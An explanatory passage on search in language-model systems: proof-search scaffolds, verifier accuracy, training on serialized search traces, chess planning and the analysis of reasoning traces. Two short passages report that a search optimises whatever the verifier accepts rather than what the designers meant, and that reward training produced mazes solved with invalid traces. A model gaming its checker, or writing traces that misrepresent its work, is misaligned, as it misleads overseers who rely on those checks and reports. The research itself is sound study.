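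No single prompt could comfortably hold 32 proposals with all their objections, so the program reduced them in rounds. It first made 16 calls, each with five proposals drawn at random. Each call could merge ideas, repair a flaw or keep two rival approaches, and had to carry forward any objection it could not answer. Further rounds reduced the 16 results to eight, five and finally one. Because the draws overlap, each original proposal appears in 2.5 calls on average, but about one in 15 appears in none. Choosing one strategy takes roughly 120 calls, including the attacks on the merged versions.

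A "readiness gate" then tests whether the strategy is definite enough to divide into sections. If it is, the program lists the sections and records which ones depend on which, so that different calls can work on independent sections in parallel. A reviewer checks each section, and several more check the assembled proof. A single specific, fatal error is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers approve. After a rejection, the program either repairs the affected section or returns to choosing a strategy.

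The scaffold also carries information from one round to the next in a directory of proved lemmas, useful observations and failed approaches, with the reasons they failed. Lin and colleagues ran it with Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, on Erdős's problem of how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had recently refuted Erdős's conjecture on this problem. After 15 rounds of exploration, Colosseum arrived at the central design of OpenAI's argument and produced a 22-page draft.

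Google DeepMind used a similar arrangement, called Cogentic, for its result on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns number systems where whole numbers can factorize in more than one way. The class group of a number system measures how badly unique factorization fails. Cogentic proved that one part of this group, the 5-torsion, has an average size of exactly 2 across one family of number systems. It ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, and Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the work.

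The fullest account of how Cogentic worked is *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In each round, an orchestrator splits the problem into several directions, and independent provers explore them in parallel. One group of reviewers examines each draft separately, and another compares all the drafts from a round to find shared mistakes. The reviewers treat every step as wrong and every citation as invented until they have strict proof otherwise. If they reject a draft but find a sound lemma in it, the system rechecks the lemma and enters it in a permanent ledger, which also records dead ends.

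The orchestrator is not allowed to offer mathematical opinions, guess the answer or favour a route, so Cogentic's mathematical judgements come from the provers and reviewers, and its progress accumulates in the ledger. Its first breakthrough improved a bound that had stood for 26 years, and the next showed that the average is finite. The researchers then asked it to try to find the exact value. It proved that the average is greater than 1, and later that it is 2. Pagano understood the proof well enough to extract its main idea only after this, and he then gave the idea back to the agents to use on other problems.

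After finishing the proof in ordinary mathematical prose, Cogentic translated the main theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The check confirmed the theorems. During the search, language model reviewers had decided what to keep.

Other systems use Lean during the search. In *Eureka* (2026), several agents work independently on the same theorem, and each can start up to eight helpers. They test individual steps in Lean before adding them to a file. As soon as one agent completes a proof that passes, the service publishes it and stops the others. This is generate and test with a verifier that accepts no invalid proofs, though each attempt is long and gets feedback along the way. *LeanMarathon* (2026) uses four kinds of agent to translate whole papers into Lean, with an automatic check on every change. It completed all seven target theorems from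 two papers, while a commercial agent failed.

Some work in this field still uses explicit tree search. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that combines a trained model with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores promising branches more often. Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and has since helped formalize solutions to open problems.

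### How much depends on the verifier

The 99.3 per cent figure for generate and test assumes a perfect verifier. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. The program returns the first answer that the verifier accepts, and the chance that this answer is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 1 per cent:

| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Chance that the returned answer is correct |
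|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| 84 in 100 | 1.2% |

The number of tries does not appear in the formula. More tries make the program more likely to return an answer, but that answer is no more likely to be correct. The rarer correct answers are, the more accurate the verifier has to be.

The last row of the table is close to a real measurement. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4 write plans for stacking blocks and then check them. GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 wrong plans. It solved 55 of 100 problems when it revised its plans until it accepted them. The same loop solved 88 when an ordinary program checked the plans instead. Kambhampati's group concluded that language models should propose plans and reliable external programs should check them.

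Huang, Chen and colleagues found something similar in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). GPT-4 answered 95.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics questions correctly at first, 91.5 per cent after reviewing and revising its answers once, and 89.0 per cent after a second review. Accuracy fell because it changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) reports that larger models excel in generation, not discrimination.

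These results are consistent with Tree of Thoughts' success in the Game of 24, where judging a state often requires only a few sums. But they cast doubt on any scaffold in which models review arguments that no program can check, which is how Colosseum handles most of its proofs.

Figures from Lin and colleagues show how far the criticism holds for 2026 models. On TCS-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3 per cent of the theorems when it answered directly and 54.0 per cent inside Colosseum. The scaffold had no formal checker for this test, so models did all the reviewing. A loop with a fallible verifier can therefore help a great deal, although these results don't show how much of the gain came from the reviews and how much from the extra attempts. A more capable model can also make the scaffold unnecessary, since GPT-5.6 Pro proved 68.0 per cent when it answered directly.

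Lin and colleagues also ran Colosseum with another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which proved 55.0 per cent of the 300 theorems. At least one of the two runs was right on 77.3 per cent of the theorems, so a perfect judge choosing between the two proofs would have reached that figure. The counts imply that exactly one proof was right on 137 theorems, and the judge's choice affects the result only on those.

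| How the program chose between the two proofs | All theorems proved | Right choice when exactly one proof was correct |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.5% | 50% |
| By Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict on its own proof | 64.7% | 72% |
| By eight critiques of that proof from Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.0% | 86% |
| With a perfect judge | 77.3% | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better than chance at judging its own proofs, unlike GPT-4 with its block-stacking plans, but another model did better still. One likely reason is that Colosseum had already used Gemini 3.1 Pro's criticism to repair the proofs, so the remaining errors would tend to be ones that this model misses. An automated grader with access to the correct proofs produced all these scores. It had agreed with experts on more than 90 per cent of 100 proofs, so the percentages are somewhat uncertain.

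In programming, the models needed even less help from a checker. Colosseum solved 213 of 222 competition problems without running any code, and 218 when it could run its programs on public examples and its own test inputs. Running code would presumably matter more for a weaker model or a system with fewer reviewers.

Results on open research problems are less encouraging. Google DeepMind's earlier system Aletheia also generates a solution, checks it with a language model and revises it, and Google DeepMind (2026) stresses that it can admit failure. But it was usually wrong in a systematic test on 700 open problems, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) presents a system called Ansatz, whose own verifier accepted nine solutions in each of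 two batches of ten research problems. The paper cautions that this is not the same as acceptance by experts, and a second round of reviews produced disagreements with the first. The formula above suggests why open problems should be harder. When correct solutions are very rare, even a good reviewer passes more wrong answers than right ones.

So models can now usefully judge their own work, at least for proofs and programs of the kind that Lin and colleagues tested. But these searches still depend on the verifier, which is why developers translate long proofs into Lean. One example is Knuth's cycles problem, which asks whether the edges of a certain network always split into three closed tours. For even sizes, one AI system had found a simple construction and checked it by computer up to size 2,000. Colosseum then drafted a 46-page proof for every even size, and Google (2026) reports that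 the result has since passed verification in Lean.

Even a perfect checker tests only what someone has specified. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what it should. A test suite accepts any program that passes, including one that works only on the tested cases. The verifier is in effect the objective of the search, so the outer program will find whatever satisfies the verifier, even where that differs from what the designers wanted. For scaffolds like FunSearch, the objective is a few lines of code that anyone can read. When a language model judges the answers, the objective is partly in the model's weights, and a certificate that no single forward pass performs a search would provide no information about which answers the model prefers.

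## Models trained on written-out search

In a scaffold such as Tree of Thoughts, ordinary code stores the list of candidates and selects which to discard. Researchers have also tried to move this job into the model. They run a classical search program on many puzzles, record its steps as text, called a serialized search, and train a transformer on these records. Given a new puzzle, the trained model writes its own serialized search, including dead ends. Ma and Sojoudi proved that a small transformer can learn depth-first search from such examples. Models can also pick up search habits without them, but a trace in a fixed format is easier to study because a program can check every line.

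### How a tree becomes a string

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses Countdown, a number game like the Game of 24 but with varying targets. The player starts with four numbers, combines any two using one of four operations, and replaces the pair with the result. There are six possible pairs, so the first move has 24 options. The second move, with three numbers left, has 12 options, and the last has four, so there are 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 ways to play a game.

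In one of their examples, the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44, and the target is 18. The trace first tries five operations, such as 74 − 44 = 30, and gives each resulting state a label that records its place in the tree. It then moves to each of the five states in turn and tries five operations from each. Finally it returns to a state with 30 and 12 left, subtracts, and reaches 18 on the 31st operation. The text shows some parts of this search and leaves out others:

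| Part of the search | Written out? | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Current state and goal | Yes | The target 18, with 24, 36 and 30 left |
| Expansion | Yes | 36 − 24 = 12, which leaves 30 and 12 |
| Backtracking and choice of the next state | Yes | An instruction to move to a labelled state |
| Goal check | Yes | A comparison of 18 with 18 |
| Heuristic values | No | The trace visits states in a certain order and gives no reason |
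| Pruning | No | Only five of the 24 possible first moves appear |

A heuristic value is a rough estimate of how far a state is from the goal. One heuristic that Gandhi and colleagues used compares the total of the remaining numbers with the target. In the example, the trace visits the first five states in order from closest to the target of 18 to farthest, with totals of 90, 106, 106, 130 and 130. These totals don't appear in the text of the trace.

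A model that learns to continue such traces therefore has to choose good states without writing down any scores. If it evaluates them at all, it does so inside its forward passes, while the text records the candidates and the states already visited. Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left out the heuristics and pruning because they expected the model to develop its own versions, which further training could then improve.

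### Stream of Search

To make the training data, the team ran 12 versions of breadth-first and depth-first search and collected 500,000 traces. Only about 57 per cent of these reached a solution, and the team kept the failures. They then trained a 250-million-parameter transformer from scratch on the traces. For comparison, they trained an identical network on the same 500,000 problems, but with only a direct path to each solution.

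On new sets of numbers, the network trained on searches solved 51.27 per cent of problems and the one trained on direct paths solved 25.73 per cent. The first network did better despite training on fewer correct solutions, about 285,000 compared with 500,000. It also solved 49 per cent of problems with targets that never appeared in training.

This comparison gives each network one attempt, but the attempts differ greatly in length. A direct path has three operations, while successful searches visited 75 states on average. The experiment shows that a model can learn to search in text and that this beats a single direct answer, but not that a long search is the best use of so many forward passes.

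The states the network visited overlapped most with those of a depth-first search using the heuristic described above, but the overlap score was only 0.57 out of 1, so the network was not a copy of any one program. It solved slightly fewer problems than the source programs did on average. Unlike them, it had to do its own arithmetic, and it made about two mistakes per trace.

Gandhi and colleagues then improved the network with two methods, STaR and APA. For STaR, they had the network generate traces for the training problems, then retrained it on the traces that reached the target. For APA, a form of reinforcement learning, they rewarded traces for being correct and short.

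| | Before | After STaR | After APA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 51.3% | 55.6% | 56.5% |
| States visited per successful trace | 75 | 66 | 65 |
| Arithmetic errors per trace | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

The improved networks also solved about 36 per cent of 10,000 training problems that the program generating the trace had failed to solve, though another of the 12 programs might have solved many of these. The networks solved about 4 per cent, or around 400, of a harder set of 10,000 problems that none of the programs they had learned from could solve.

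### Searchformer and shorter traces

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained transformers on the steps of A\* search. For a maze, the trace has one line when A\* adds a cell to its list of options and another when it picks that cell to explore. Each line gives the cell's coordinates, its distance from the start and its estimated distance to the goal. The trace therefore includes the scores that Stream of Search leaves out. However, it does not show how the scores are compared, so to write the next pick, the network still has to find the cell on the list with the lowest sum of the two distances.

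On more than 90 per cent of test mazes, the transformers imitated A* without a wrong token, in traces thousands of tokens long. Networks trained to give the path directly needed about ten times as many training examples to do as well.

The team also trained the network to shorten its own searches in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network wrote 32 different traces for each training puzzle. The team kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, if it was shorter than the original trace, and trained the network on the resulting set of traces. The model produced after three rounds was called Searchformer. On puzzles it solved optimally, its traces were on average 26.8 per cent shorter than those of A*.

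| Network | Parameters | Solved | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| A* trace, then plan | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Searchformer, after three rounds | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Plan only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

For Sokoban puzzles of this size, writing out the search mainly reduces the size of the network needed, since the large network that wrote only the plan did about as well as Searchformer.

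A* has to explore enough states to be sure that no shorter path exists, but Searchformer only has to end with the right plan, so it can skip states it has learned to ignore. Lehnert and colleagues describe the shorter traces as the result of discovering a more efficient way to search. Searchformer probably also computes within its forward passes some of what A* worked out by exploring, which matters for anyone who wants to read the search from its text.

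### A chess model used in three ways

Both of these projects compared networks trained on different data. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested closely related models in three ways, with the model answering directly, writing out a search tree, or relying on an outer program to do the search.

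The starting point was a transformer of 2.7 billion parameters trained only on board games written as text. It learned chess from 3.1 billion positions in which Stockfish, a strong chess program, had estimated the chance of winning after different moves. Given a position, the model lists the legal moves, follows each with one of 64 tokens representing the chance of winning, and then names the best move.

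Schultz and colleagues call this playing without search, since the model considers no replies. But the model does write out candidate moves and their evaluations, and it does so over different forward passes. If its final choice depends on those evaluations, the direct answer is also a search across passes, one that looks a single move ahead. In the strongest version, the surrounding software computes an average over the 64 tokens for each move, weighted by the model's probabilities, and picks the move with the highest average.

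For the outer search, a program runs Monte Carlo tree search with the model as its guide. Each simulation goes as follows:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried, until it reaches a position it has not examined.
2. The model works out the new position, lists the legal moves and estimates their value.
3. The program passes the best of these values back up the tree and updates every move on the way.

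After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has tried most often. Earlier systems of this kind used a separate program to apply the rules, but in chess this one relies on the model for that too. The model is accurate enough for this, as its lists of legal moves were more than 99.9 per cent correct in puzzle positions from real games.

Playing strength rose steadily with the number of simulations. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which the difference between two players predicts their results:

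| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct answer) | 2923 | |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3088 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 seconds |

By the Elo formula, a 286-point lead means the model with 2,000 simulations would score about 84 per cent against the same model without them. The model's weights are the same in every row, so the whole difference comes from the outer loop. The absolute ratings are less reliable because Schultz and colleagues anchored them to ratings from fast games, in which a program that takes 12 minutes per move would lose on time.

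Most of the strength comes from the evaluations. When the same kind of tree search evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game, it reached a rating of 805 with 100 simulations, more than 2,000 points below the model's direct answer. Searching helped more in Connect Four, where the model was weaker to begin with. On a separate scale for that game, the model's rating rose from 98 for a direct answer to 342 with 100 simulations and 499 with 1,000.

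To get the model to write the tree itself, the team trained it further on a mixture of its earlier data and search trees written out as text. The prompt sets the tree's depth in moves and the number of options to consider at each point. In a single call, the model then lists the moves, follows the best few, evaluates the positions they lead to and carries the results back to the first move. It wrote a tree of the requested shape for 99.6 per cent of a sample of 5,980 positions.

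In one example, the model first ranks a move to the square d6 highest. It then looks one move further along its three best options and switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move. In general, the model plays better when the prompt asks for a larger search tree. Schultz and colleagues tested trees up to two moves deep with up to four options at each point. Since only the prompt changes, the improvement must come from the longer output.

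The written tree and the outer search are harder to compare with each other. The written tree required further training, and the team stopped its test games as soon as one side had a decisive advantage, whereas the outer search played its games to the end. The team stopped the games early because the training trees did not include the quickest wins, so the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in positions it had already won.

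### One long search or many guesses

An outer program can also use a model that never backtracks, by asking it for many answers and checking each one. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with written-out search, using the same amount of computation for both. The backtracking model learned from depth-first search traces. The direct model learned only from the correct paths in those traces and made as many attempts at each problem as the computation allowed. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, as it would with a perfect verifier.

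The direct model did better than the backtracking model at every budget in Countdown, but worse in 9 × 9 Sudoku. The networks were tiny, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku, and each test had 200 problems.

The Countdown result doesn't contradict Stream of Search, which compared one search with one direct answer. Qin and colleagues allowed the direct model many answers. Many short answers take less compute than one text of the same total length, because attention takes more compute per token as a text grows.

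They attribute much of the contrast between the games to depth. A Countdown solution takes three steps, while the Sudoku puzzles had about 60 empty cells. A model that picks the right step nine times in ten gets three in a row right 73 per cent of the time, but 60 in a row only 0.2 per cent of the time. Independent attempts are then nearly useless, and a model that can return to its last good step has a large advantage. Mirtaheri and colleagues found a similar gap between long and short chains of thought on graph problems.

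The Sudoku traces were also better than the Countdown ones. The program that wrote them solved 98 per cent of its problems, while the Countdown program solved 57 per cent. The Countdown model copied its program closely, including the wasted steps. It tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the program, and making the network larger did not help. The direct model improved with size and needed fewer than ten attempts on most of the problems it solved.

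Qin and colleagues then left one step of the search out of the Countdown traces, so the model had to do that step internally. This made the backtracking model about as good as the direct one. Writing out every step had used tokens on work the network could do within its forward passes. How much of the search a model writes out therefore depends partly on which steps its training traces include, not only on what the network can do.

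After reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, the backtracking model solved nearly 70 per cent of the Countdown problems, more than the program it had learned from, and its searches resembled that program's less. The direct model, also after reinforcement learning, solved just over 40 per cent on the first attempt, but its answers became so similar to one another that further attempts solved few more problems.

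In its review of earlier research, a 2026 paper on training models to recover from errors cites Qin and colleagues and *How much backtracking is enough?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025), and concludes that the value of backtracking depends strongly on the task and the training data.

### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), from Subbarao Kambhampati's group, tested whether a model that writes out a search and then gives the right answer got that answer from the search. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to solve mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. One network learned from correct A* traces. For another, they shuffled the traces so that each maze was followed by a different maze's trace and then by its own correct path.

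They also wrote a program that replays each trace and rejects it at the first illegal step, such as entering a wall or exploring a cell that was never on the list. The program also rejects a trace if its path differs from the one the network gives. The training mazes were of two kinds, one with corridors that never form loops and one with walls placed at random. The team tested the networks on new mazes of the same kind and on unfamiliar mazes shaped like caves.

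| Training mazes | Traces in training | Solved, same kind | Valid traces among those solved | Solved, caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | None | 10.0% | | 0.1% |
| Corridors | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Corridors | From other mazes | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | From other mazes | 89.1% | 0% | 95.4% |

The shuffled traces were therefore at least as useful as the correct ones in these tests, and much more useful on mazes with random walls. The traces did help, since the network without any solved only 10 per cent of the corridor mazes, but they didn't need to describe a search of the maze being solved.

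Training on a mix of correct and shuffled traces gave worse results than training on only one kind, at least until most of the traces were shuffled. *Position* (2025), which argues against calling such text "thinking", suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than what the traces mean.

Reinforcement learning did not make the traces more reliable either. For the network trained on correct traces of mazes with random walls, it raised the share of mazes solved from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of solved mazes with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. The rewards depended only on the final path, so the training did not discourage illegal steps in the trace.

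The length of a trace can also be a poor guide to how hard a problem is. When the network trained on corridor mazes solved new corridor mazes, it wrote longer traces for the ones that took A* longer, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On mazes with random walls, which were unlike those it was trained on, the correlation was 0.02.

Valmeekam and colleagues do not identify how the network finds a path after writing about an unrelated maze. The network may use the passes that write the trace to process the real maze as well, leaving results in the cache for later passes. Alternatively, the traces may only have made training easier. In the first case, the solution would still take many passes, but the text would not show the work.

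The experiment shows that a network can do well on these mazes without a relevant trace, but not that the network trained on correct traces ignores its own. Nearly all that network's correct answers on corridor mazes came with a flawless trace. This might suggest that the path depends on the trace, but the network had learned to write such traces whether or not it used them. A direct test would be to change a step in the trace and see whether the path changes, as in the test for the restaurant ratings. The poor results with random walls might also be a sign of dependence, because a network that relies on its search will get the path wrong when the search goes wrong.

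The result also applies only where the answer is separate from the trace. In the mazes, the network writes a search and then gives the path again from the beginning. In Stream of Search, the solution is a series of operations inside the trace. Gandhi and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the trace contained a correct series, so a trace about other numbers would fail. Some of the dead ends around the solution might still be unnecessary.

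### Proofs and failed branches

Two methods from 2026 also make the written steps part of the answer, using language models that already had general training. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) trained small models to prove statements from a list of facts and rules. Each line of the trace gives a conclusion, the facts it follows from and the rule that connects them. One wrong step in the proof makes the whole answer wrong, so a model cannot succeed with an invalid argument, although it can still include unnecessary valid steps.

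The models write only steps, in the order A* would take them, without the costs and estimates that Searchformer writes down. Before training, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters proved almost nothing. After training on A* traces followed by reinforcement learning, it proved up to 93.5 per cent of the statements in ProofWriter, a set of short logic problems. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model given only examples in its prompt, proved 79.6 per cent.

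Opedal and colleagues also varied how well informed the A* search in the training traces was. At one extreme, it had no estimate of the distance to the goal and explored widely. At the other, it had the exact distance and made few detours. The well-informed traces worked best on ProofWriter. On a second set of problems with much larger search spaces, models trained on those traces wrote efficient proofs but had low accuracy, and traces from the uninformed search worked best.

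This fits the known limits of a single forward pass. Training on traces without detours teaches a model to take the right step immediately, so its forward passes have to compute which way the goal lies. The models could learn this on small problems, but on larger ones they did better when they could write down steps that turned out to be useless.

The other method trains a model to recover from mistakes. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt problems while a checking program marked the branches that failed. They then trained the model to end each failed branch with an instruction to return to an earlier step and a reason for doing so. When the model writes such an instruction, a small outer program deletes everything after that step, so the search depends on both the model and the program.

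Deleting a failed branch also deletes the evidence that it failed, so the model may repeat the mistake. The team therefore had the program insert a short summary of the abandoned branch. In 4 × 4 Sudoku, these summaries clearly increased the number of puzzles solved.

In their main test, the model has to find a way through a graph but sees only the moves available from its current node, and the rest appears as it explores. No single pass at the start could plan the route, however capable the network is, because the input does not yet contain the rest of the graph. The search therefore almost certainly takes place over many forward passes. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained only on successful routes reached the goal in 3.8 per cent of cases. The same model trained with failed branches reached it in 76.5 per cent and backtracked about twice per attempt, nearly half the time to exactly the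 point where it had gone wrong.

The gains on ordinary puzzles were smaller. On the mixed set of small Sudokus, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 82 per cent after training with failed branches and 65 per cent after training only on correct solutions. On block-stacking problems, the figures in the detailed results are 50.4 and 29.4 per cent, a gain of 21 points, but the paper's abstract reports a gain of 13.

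In Sudoku, three rounds of training on failed branches instead of one made the model better at choosing where to backtrack to, but the model usually solved fewer puzzles. In the block-stacking test, Beresnev and colleagues found nearly 700 problems that only the model trained with failed branches could solve, but backtracking helped in only a little over 11 per cent of them. In most of the others, training on failed branches had apparently taught the model to avoid the mistakes in the first place.

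## Whether reasoning models search in their traces

The networks in the previous section learned to search from examples that researchers had prepared. Today's reasoning models get much of their skill from a reward for reaching the correct answer, which does not prescribe any search algorithm. Their traces still contain what look like search steps. For example, a model tries an approach, writes "wait, that can't be right" and starts again from an earlier step. Researchers disagree about whether such passages lead the model to its answer or merely imitate how people write when they work on a problem.

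### Rewarding only the answer

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes several traces. A program gives each trace a reward of 1 if its final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded traces more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek also applied this method directly to a base model, a network that has only learned to predict text.

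DeepSeek-R1's training algorithm, GRPO, compares each trace with the others for the same problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula. If trace i has reward rᵢ, and the group has mean reward r̄ and standard deviation σ, the trace's advantage is, apart from a tiny constant,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

If four of 16 traces are correct, each correct trace gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The advantage applies to every token in the trace. If a model tries a wrong approach, rejects it and then finds the answer, training reinforces the sentence that rejected the approach along with the rest of the trace.

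Training can favour searching because, as with generate and test, a trace with several attempts is more likely to reach the correct answer than a trace with one. But the model must be able to check its results. It must also already write such traces occasionally, because training can only reinforce what the model has produced.

### Telling search from its imitation

A model is searching in its trace if it meets three conditions:

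1. Candidates appear. The trace contains at least two options that the model could pursue.
2. Their evaluation changes the next step. The model tends to continue with options it has judged promising and to leave those it has judged bad.
3. Intervening on the evaluation changes the outcome. If someone alters a judgement in the trace and lets the model continue, it pursues a different option or gives a different answer.

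Suppose a model is trying to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. It writes "30 × 4 = 120, which is too high" and then tries 30 − 25. As with the restaurant ratings, one could change "too high" to "promising". If the model now keeps working with 120, that is good evidence of search in the text. If it still turns to 30 − 25, the words may have played no part in its choice, or the model may have evaluated 120 again inside its forward passes, so it could still be searching in a way that the text does not show.

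### Habits that training strengthens

Some base models improve much more from this training than others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way on the number game Countdown. Both started out poor at the game, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the problems and Llama about 30 per cent.

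The team used another language model to look for four behaviors in the traces: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that fails), setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the target). Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, and its improvement coincided with more verification and backtracking. Llama showed little of either throughout. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, showed more of these behaviors but still rarely backtracked.

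To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the team first trained Llama on a small set of examples that contained them, which they call priming. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen under the same reinforcement learning. Examples with empty traces, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left it at roughly 30 to 35 per cent, so longer text alone was not enough. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two.

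Priming worked just as well when every example had the right habits but reached a wrong answer. Apparently the examples only had to show the model how to try things and check them, and training could then reward the traces in which this worked. Valmeekam and colleagues had already shown with mazes that traces can help in training even when they don't solve the problem at hand.

These models may never have trained on the output of a search program, but people write about their failed attempts. Gandhi and colleagues found occasional backtracking and verification in ordinary mathematical web pages. They rewrote pages containing these behaviors into worked problems and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of them. After reinforcement learning, this version also matched Qwen, while a version trained on pages with little backtracking or verification did not.

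Late in training, Qwen stopped writing judgements such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one solution after another until one worked. Its traces then listed the candidates but not the evaluations, much like the traces of Stream of Search.

*Satori* (2025) deliberately uses priming followed by reinforcement learning to teach a model what it calls autoregressive search. The 7-billion-parameter model first learns, from a small set of examples, a format for reflecting on its work and exploring new strategies. Large-scale reinforcement learning then improves how it uses the format. The aim is for one model to search without the usual guidance of an external verifier. By contrast, the models of Beresnev and colleagues needed an outer program to check their backtracking instructions and remove failed branches. *Satori* reports state-of-the-art results for its time on mathematical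 reasoning tests. These results alone don't show that the reflections guide the model, since extra training on mathematics could also have produced them.

### Rebuilding the tree

Researchers find the candidates in a long trace by turning it back into a tree. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this called LCoT2Tree. A language model first summarizes the trace as a list of main steps. The tool then cuts the trace into "thoughts" at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The language model assigns each thought to one or more steps and labels it as continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification. If a thought returns to an earlier step, the tool starts a new branch there.

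The team collected 2,000 answers, half of them correct, from each of five reasoning models on each of four tests. They then trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct from either the length of the trace or the shape of its tree. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Model | Length, average | Tree, average | Length, MMLU-Pro | Tree, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.8% | 75.4% | 60.0% | 72.4% |
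| QwQ-32B | 68.2% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4% | 77.1% | 63.0% | 75.9% |
| Seed-1.5-Thinking-pro | 67.3% | 71.2% | 63.6% | 70.8% |
| Grok-3-mini-beta | 67.4% | 75.7% | 55.5% | 70.7% |

MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, showed the largest gains. Wrong answers tended to come from trees with too many branches at one point or with hardly any. The classifier also helped choose among ten answers to a programming problem. For the first model in the table, the classifier chose correctly 61.5 per cent of the time on a set of hard problems, compared with 56.9 per cent for always taking the shortest answer.

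Traces branch, and the branching is related to whether the model succeeds. But the tool creates a new thought wherever the model writes "Wait", even if nothing changes afterwards. A difficult problem could also cause both the extra branches and the wrong answer.

A board game allows a stricter analysis, because each candidate is a definite move. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board, where players may place a piece on any empty square. They then used GPT-5 to extract every move considered in 9,696 traces from 14 models. Models that wrote larger search trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B played at two levels of reasoning effort with the same weights, and it wrote larger trees and won more often at the higher level.

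The number of first moves considered predicted the win rate, and the depth of the tree did not improve the prediction further. The models looked 1.8 moves ahead on average, counting both players' moves. Estimates for people playing this game range from four to six, but researchers inferred those from the moves people made, not from a record of their thoughts.

Chen and colleagues then tested which parts of the tree explained the chosen move. They scored positions by features such as unblocked rows of two or three pieces. Their full-tree model scored the ends of the branches and worked backwards, assuming that each player picks the best move. Their myopic model scored only the position right after each candidate move. The myopic model predicted the choices better for every language model they analysed. When the two models predicted different moves and one was right, the myopic model was right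 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times.

A formula that ignored the trace did worse than either. Part of this difference is built into the comparison, because that formula had to choose among all legal moves, while the others chose only among moves named in the trace. The full-tree model may also do badly because the traces cover few of the opponent's replies, which makes the deep scores unreliable. Even if the myopic model is right, comparing several moves by the positions they lead to is still a search one move deep.

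### Checks that confirm and searches that wander

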